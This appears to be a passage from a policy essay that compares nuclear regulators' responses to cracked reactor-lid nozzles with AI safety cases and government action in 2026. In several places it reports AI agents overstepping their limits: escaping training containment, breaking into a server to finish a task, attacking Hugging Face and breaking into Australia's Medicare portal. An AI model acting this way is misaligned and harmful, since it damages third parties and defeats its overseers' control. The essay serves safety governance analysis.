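The third claim is the most like the ban on pressure boundary leaks, because the permitted number is zero. But whether the claim holds depends on what counts as "subversion". An agent that breaks into a server to finish a task may be working against its developer's intentions or may just be overeager, and a company that wanted to keep its claim could choose the milder description. The label mattered as much at Davis-Besse, where the leak was tolerable only while it counted as "unidentified".

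OpenAI's statement that frontier training should have no live internet access leaves less room for argument. If an agent in a frontier training run reaches the live internet, containment has failed, whatever the agent was trying to do. To make the statement work like a technical specification, OpenAI would also have to say how quickly the run must stop and what must be true before it restarts.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement if fully implemented, but doubted that they would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. His most useful objection is that an escape attempt should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. NRC faced the same choice over the nozzles, where it could act on cracks or wait for leaks. Counting only successful escapes is like waiting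 for a leak, since a blocked attempt resembles the cracks at Millstone 2, which had not yet gone through the wall.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), written by specialists in safety assurance, also finds significant limitations in the way alignment researchers have adapted safety cases from older industries. If every model needs its own safety case at the pace of 2026, a team with a few weeks to write one could easily reuse the previous argument without checking whether its evidence still holds. OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how people use the model afterwards.

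A safety case also needs people willing to say it is wrong, and OpenAI's guidelines provide for recording dissent. On 1 October, three days after their publication, it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. OpenAI accuses them of passing on sensitive information, some of it to an outside evaluation group, without following proper procedures. It says it does not fire people for raising concerns, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni reply that they acted within the norms of the time and ask for clear operating procedures.

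Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the dismissals. But the request is reasonable either way, because staff who don't know which disclosures are allowed will be slower to tell an outside evaluator that a claim has failed. OpenAI also currently decides whether a claim has failed. Its internal advisory group may review safety decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them, but no outside body has to agree before a model moves to the next stage.

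## When warnings are acted on

Investigators wrote hundreds of pages about Davis-Besse because its reactor lid had a hole in it. Nobody writes such a report when staff find rust in a filter, trace it to a small leak and fix the leak. Anyone who knows the nuclear industry only from its famous failures will therefore overestimate how often it ignores warnings.

The cracked nozzles allow a partial correction because, from 1991 onwards, regulators and operators in several countries had similar evidence about the same alloy and responded quite differently. They did so years before anyone saw the hole in Ohio.

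### The same cracks in three countries

The earliest warning came in 1959, when the French researcher Henri Coriou found in laboratory tests that Alloy 600, the nickel alloy in the nozzles, could crack in very pure hot water. Other researchers failed to reproduce the result and suggested that impurities had got into his equipment. According to the NRC's *U.S. Plant Experience With Alloy 600 Cracking and Boric Acid Corrosion*, Coriou repeated the tests and said he got cracks where others had not because he strained the metal harder and ran the tests for many months. Other researchers eventually got similar cracks.

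In 1991, a pressure test at the Bugey 3 reactor in France revealed a leaking nozzle in the reactor's lid. The crack was about 50 millimetres long on the inside of the nozzle and about 2 millimetres long on the outside. Checks at the Bugey 4 and Fessenheim 1 reactors soon found more cracks. French officials wrote in the event notice, archived by the Laka Foundation, that the cracks did not endanger the strength of the nozzles. They still announced checks across the country's plants and systematic monitoring from then on.

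NRC staff came to a similar technical view in November 1993, concluding that nozzle cracking was not an immediate safety concern. They reasoned that the cracks would mostly run along the nozzle and would leak detectably before the nozzle failed, and that workers on routine inspection rounds would see the leak before it did much damage to the lid.

They required very different things of operators. The French rule made operators strip off the insulation and examine the nozzles at every refuelling outage. French operators replaced six lids in 1993 and 1994 and had ordered 29 by the time of a 1994 industry workshop. Operators in Spain, Sweden and Japan were also planning replacements. Japan went further than France in one respect. According to GAO, it replaced the lids it considered most susceptible before anyone had found a crack in them.

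American operators examined the nozzles at three plants in 1994. They found nothing at Point Beach, many very shallow marks in one nozzle at Oconee, and three cracks in one nozzle at D.C. Cook, which the operator left in place until 1996. Most plants went on relying on visual checks for leaks, even though in 1993 the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had sent operators a detailed account of what happened at Bugey and asked them to look for better ways of detecting cracks.

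The industry relied heavily on calculations. One analysis concluded that a crack would take more than 40 years to grow far enough around a nozzle to be dangerous, and another put it at more than 90 years. In 1996 the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, told NRC that the problem was primarily economic. NRC disagreed, but in 1997 it asked operators only for information about their plans and later accepted the answers. In 2001 crews at Oconee found large cracks of the kind the industry had called improbable. NRC's own task force concluded in 2002 that the agency had accepted the industry's position without independently checking several key assumptions. NRC staff had also treated some lessons from abroad as if they did not apply.

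American experts had foreseen the danger fairly well. In its 1993 reports, the industry considered the possibility that a leaking nozzle would corrode a lid, and Jack Strosnider of the NRC told an international conference in 1995 that such corrosion could be fast. French crews could see any corrosion without having predicted it, because they removed the insulation to look for cracks, which also exposed the steel.

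### What made the difference

French operators had to examine the nozzles as part of the outage, whether or not anyone had decided that a particular stain was important. In the United States, somebody had to make a fresh case for each step, against a calculation that the step was unnecessary. An American operator could satisfy the regulator with an argument about nozzles it had not examined.

According to the NRC, experience by 2005 suggested that examining a lid completely cost more than replacing it and exposed workers to more radiation. If that is right, requiring operators to keep inspecting a lid nearly amounts to requiring them to replace it. American operators had no duty to keep inspecting in the 1990s, so they were comparing the price of a new lid with the price of leaving the old one alone.

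US plant owners behaved much more like the French once their position changed. NRC later reported that after the inspections of 2002, most US plants with this type of reactor bought new lids made of an alloy much less likely to crack. The agency ordered specific inspections in February 2003 and made them a permanent rule in 2008. FirstEnergy's $640 million bill must also have influenced the owners, so the new inspection rules cannot be the only reason they replaced the lids.

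Other differences between the countries complicate this comparison. One company, EDF, ran the French fleet of similar reactors, so a crack at one was obvious evidence about the others and a single decision could cover them all. The French had also found more cracks, in about 6.5 percent of the nozzles they had inspected by 2000. American operators had found fewer, partly because they had inspected fewer nozzles. It is also unclear whether every foreign precaution helped. France and Sweden installed more sensitive leak monitors, but the NRC thought that even these could miss the tiny leaks typical of a cracked nozzle. Japan's choice of lids did not prevent every leak, since a 2004 inspection at its Ohi 3 reactor found boric acid from a leak at the lid.

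The American response to the August 2001 bulletin allows a second comparison, among companies under one regulator. The bulletin only asked for inspections, yet the licensees of five of the seven highly susceptible reactors sent plans to meet the deadline. Some may already have had a refuelling outage due that autumn, which would have made it easy to agree, and the plans do not prove that the inspections took place. Still, asking seems to have worked with most of the companies that received the bulletin. It did not work with FirstEnergy, whose reactor lid was in the worst condition, and NRC could not have known that beforehand.

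For AI, a rule modelled on the French one might require an outside check of a developer's test environments before every large training run, and more frequent checks after an agent escapes from one. Nobody would have to argue about whether an odd message between agents was serious enough to justify a check. The expense of the checks would give the developer a reason to build environments that agents could not escape. But a badly designed check could become a formality, as cleaning the coolers did at Davis-Besse.

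### Hindsight in both directions

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate, after learning an outcome, how foreseeable it was. The NRC's task force concluded that the damage at Davis-Besse was preventable, but its members already knew about the hole when they reviewed the files. That knowledge likely made earlier signs, such as rust in a filter, look much more alarming.

The French and Japanese acted on the cracks in the early 1990s without knowing about the hole. Their decisions show that acting was a real option at the time, and that sensible people chose it. This is better evidence against NRC's approach than the hole itself, which could in principle have been very bad luck.

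A good precaution can also look foolish in hindsight, because a prevented accident leaves nothing to investigate. In October 2021 EDF found cracks in the safety-system pipes of a French reactor during an ultrasonic check required every ten years. It inspected and repaired other reactors with the same fault. The outages cut its 2022 output by 81.7 terawatt-hours, and EDF had to buy replacement power when prices were very high. Nuclear Engineering International reported an estimated cost of €29 billion.

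No one knows how many of those pipes would have failed. If a serious accident would have cost €290 billion (an invented figure), the outages were worth it on financial grounds alone only if they removed at least a 1 in 10 chance of one. EDF might reasonably have thought the chance much lower and shut the reactors down anyway, because its licence and the public's trust were also at stake. But acting on warnings is expensive, and a country that does it consistently will pay for some unnecessary repairs.

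The same problem affects any judgement of AI developers. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and will probably never be able to show what it avoided by doing so. A list of AI incidents includes the warnings that developers missed but omits most of those they acted on in time.

### Would a disaster help?

In debates about AI, a "warning shot" usually means an event that people expect to prompt action against a larger danger. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a collection of cases from other technologies, quotes a stricter definition under which the event must itself be a global catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face was far from a global catastrophe. It was perhaps closer to what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has called a fire alarm, which need not hurt anyone but creates "common knowledge that action is now due and socially acceptable".

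Major incidents do not always move governments, though many people in AI policy expect a clear one to do so. They argue that the danger seems remote until a system does visible damage, and that the usual political obstacles then give way. Their best example is Chernobyl. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and within five months governments had negotiated two treaties, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping after them. But this example was also chosen because governments acted. Three Mile Island produced no treaty. COVID-19 killed millions of people and may have started in a laboratory, yet by 2023 AI Impacts could find no significant change in policy on risky virus research.

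Sceptics think that people would explain an AI disaster away. If attacks grow slowly in number and severity, each one will seem only slightly worse than what people are used to. A pandemic might carry no trace of the AI model that helped someone design the virus. Even when the cause is plain, the victims may decide they need more AI, since a bank attacked by AI agents will want AI agents to defend it. These are good arguments, and the last seems particularly hard to answer. But sceptics sometimes set a standard that few events could meet, such as an international halt to frontier development, and so count even a strong new reporting law as a failure. They also expected attribution to be harder than it was in July, when OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents a week after it ended. But Hugging Face could not have traced it alone, so the next victim may depend on the developer's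 honesty.

Another group thinks governments could act on warnings about AI without a disaster. Public concern about AI has grown for years without one, and politicians who believed that a single accident could kill them and their families would surely treat that risk like the threat of a war. Governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had exploded one.

AI Impacts provides some support for this view. The cloning of Dolly the sheep harmed nobody, yet AI Impacts lists it among the events that contributed to a double-digit rise in opposition to genetically modified organisms in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. The harm from Three Mile Island was too small to measure, but no new nuclear plant began construction in the United States for decades afterwards. However, AI Impacts rates both Dolly and mad cow disease, which it links to the same backlash, as having low relevance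 to genetically modified organisms. The public can evidently react strongly to an event that has little to do with the technology. The nuclear weapons example has a worse problem, because governments understood the danger and then built thousands of warheads.

A comparison of past crises suggests that preparation matters more than the size of the disaster. When Chernobyl exploded, the International Atomic Energy Agency already had nuclear experts and people who could draft a treaty, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Radiation over Sweden left little doubt about where the accident had happened. When scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, diplomats had been working on the problem for years and the chemical company DuPont had developed substitutes for the gases responsible. When COVID-19 emerged, the World Health Organization was already in place, but there was no agreement on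 where the virus came from. The resulting pandemic agreement took more than three years to negotiate, has no direct enforcement and does not include the United States.

On this account, clear attribution and existing institutions determine whether a crisis leads to an international agreement. Fukushima doesn't fit this well. The 2011 accident got the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, its cause was clear and the same agency was ready to act, but internationally it led only to a non-binding action plan. It had large effects in Japan and in Germany, which decided to close all its reactors. Much less of the harm crossed borders than after Chernobyl, which may explain the weaker international response. But when there are so few cases and people choose the conditions after they know the results, they can easily find an extra condition to explain each exception.

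### What governments did in 2026

The summer's incidents met several of these conditions. OpenAI accepted that its agents were responsible. Some of the harm crossed a border, as when one agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal. But nobody died, and no international body had the standing on AI that the International Atomic Energy Agency had on reactors in 1986.

Governments certainly paid attention, but much less of what they did was binding.

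| Response | What it bound anyone to do, as of early December | Link to the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission investigation, confirmed on 30 September | No new rule; the commission was using powers it already had | Began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack |
| White House accord, 29 September | Nothing enforceable | Followed them, with other pressures at work |
| US–China incident channel, announced on 25 September | No limit on either country's developers | Followed them, as part of a wider summit |
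| EU information requests and California's suit | Answers to the EU's requests; the suit was undecided | Direct, but under older laws |
| Bills in Congress | Nothing, since none had become law | Direct in some cases |

An industry-wide investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, shows how easily an incident can get too much credit for regulatory action. Axios reported that the investigation was already under way when OpenAI made its disclosure. About ten weeks after the disclosure, Reuters's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that an official had confirmed the investigation. The attack may have widened it or made it more urgent, but did not start it. AI Impacts notes a similar problem with Three Mile Island, since US utilities had cancelled many planned reactors before the accident.

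Like NRC's 2001 bulletin on reactor nozzles, the White House accord began as a government request, and the six companies agreed to it. If plants' response to the bulletin is any guide, most of the companies may do roughly what they promised about auditors and board committees. Both measures are weakest when complying would be costly enough to give a company reason to refuse or delay. NRC had drafted a shutdown order when FirstEnergy held out, but the White House has no equivalent for a company that ignores the accord.

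The channel between Washington and Beijing could become more important than it looks, because a government that can ask about a strange attack might not mistake a runaway agent for a deliberate act by the other government. But the channel can help only if someone uses it. The Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours about Chernobyl until Swedish workers had detected the radiation, two days after the explosion, and an AI incident may leave nothing that a neighbour can measure. The two governments have not yet agreed on a name for the talks that go with the channel. The United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

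Industry staff also pressed for action by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that helped draw attention to the risks, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for the industry to slow down. This is some evidence that argument can work without a catastrophe. But the letter could not bind the companies, and the people who signed it had no power to pass a law.

Events up to early December fit the emphasis on existing institutions fairly well. The EU's AI Office and California's attorney general had legal powers before July, and both used them within months. No federal agency had authority over the training of frontier models, and the White House obtained only promises. But politics explains this about as well. President Trump opposed slowing AI down, and a government that wanted an agency with such powers could have started to create one, so the same reluctance may explain both the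 lack of an agency and the mild response.

It is also too early to conclude that Congress has explained the incidents away, because in early December less than five months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face. The Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, and Congress passed the resulting Oil Pollution Act in 1990. The National Research Act followed in 1974, two years after Americans learned that researchers in the Tuskegee study had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. Even the NRC, which had full authority over reactors and a visible hole as evidence, took 11 months to order specific inspections across the industry.

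The wait for a rule matters more for AI, however. NRC kept Davis-Besse shut while it decided what to require of other plants, and those plants inspected their reactor lids in 2002, before NRC ordered them to. OpenAI was training its most capable models again by 1 October, and if a rule took 11 months to arrive, newer models would probably have replaced them by then.
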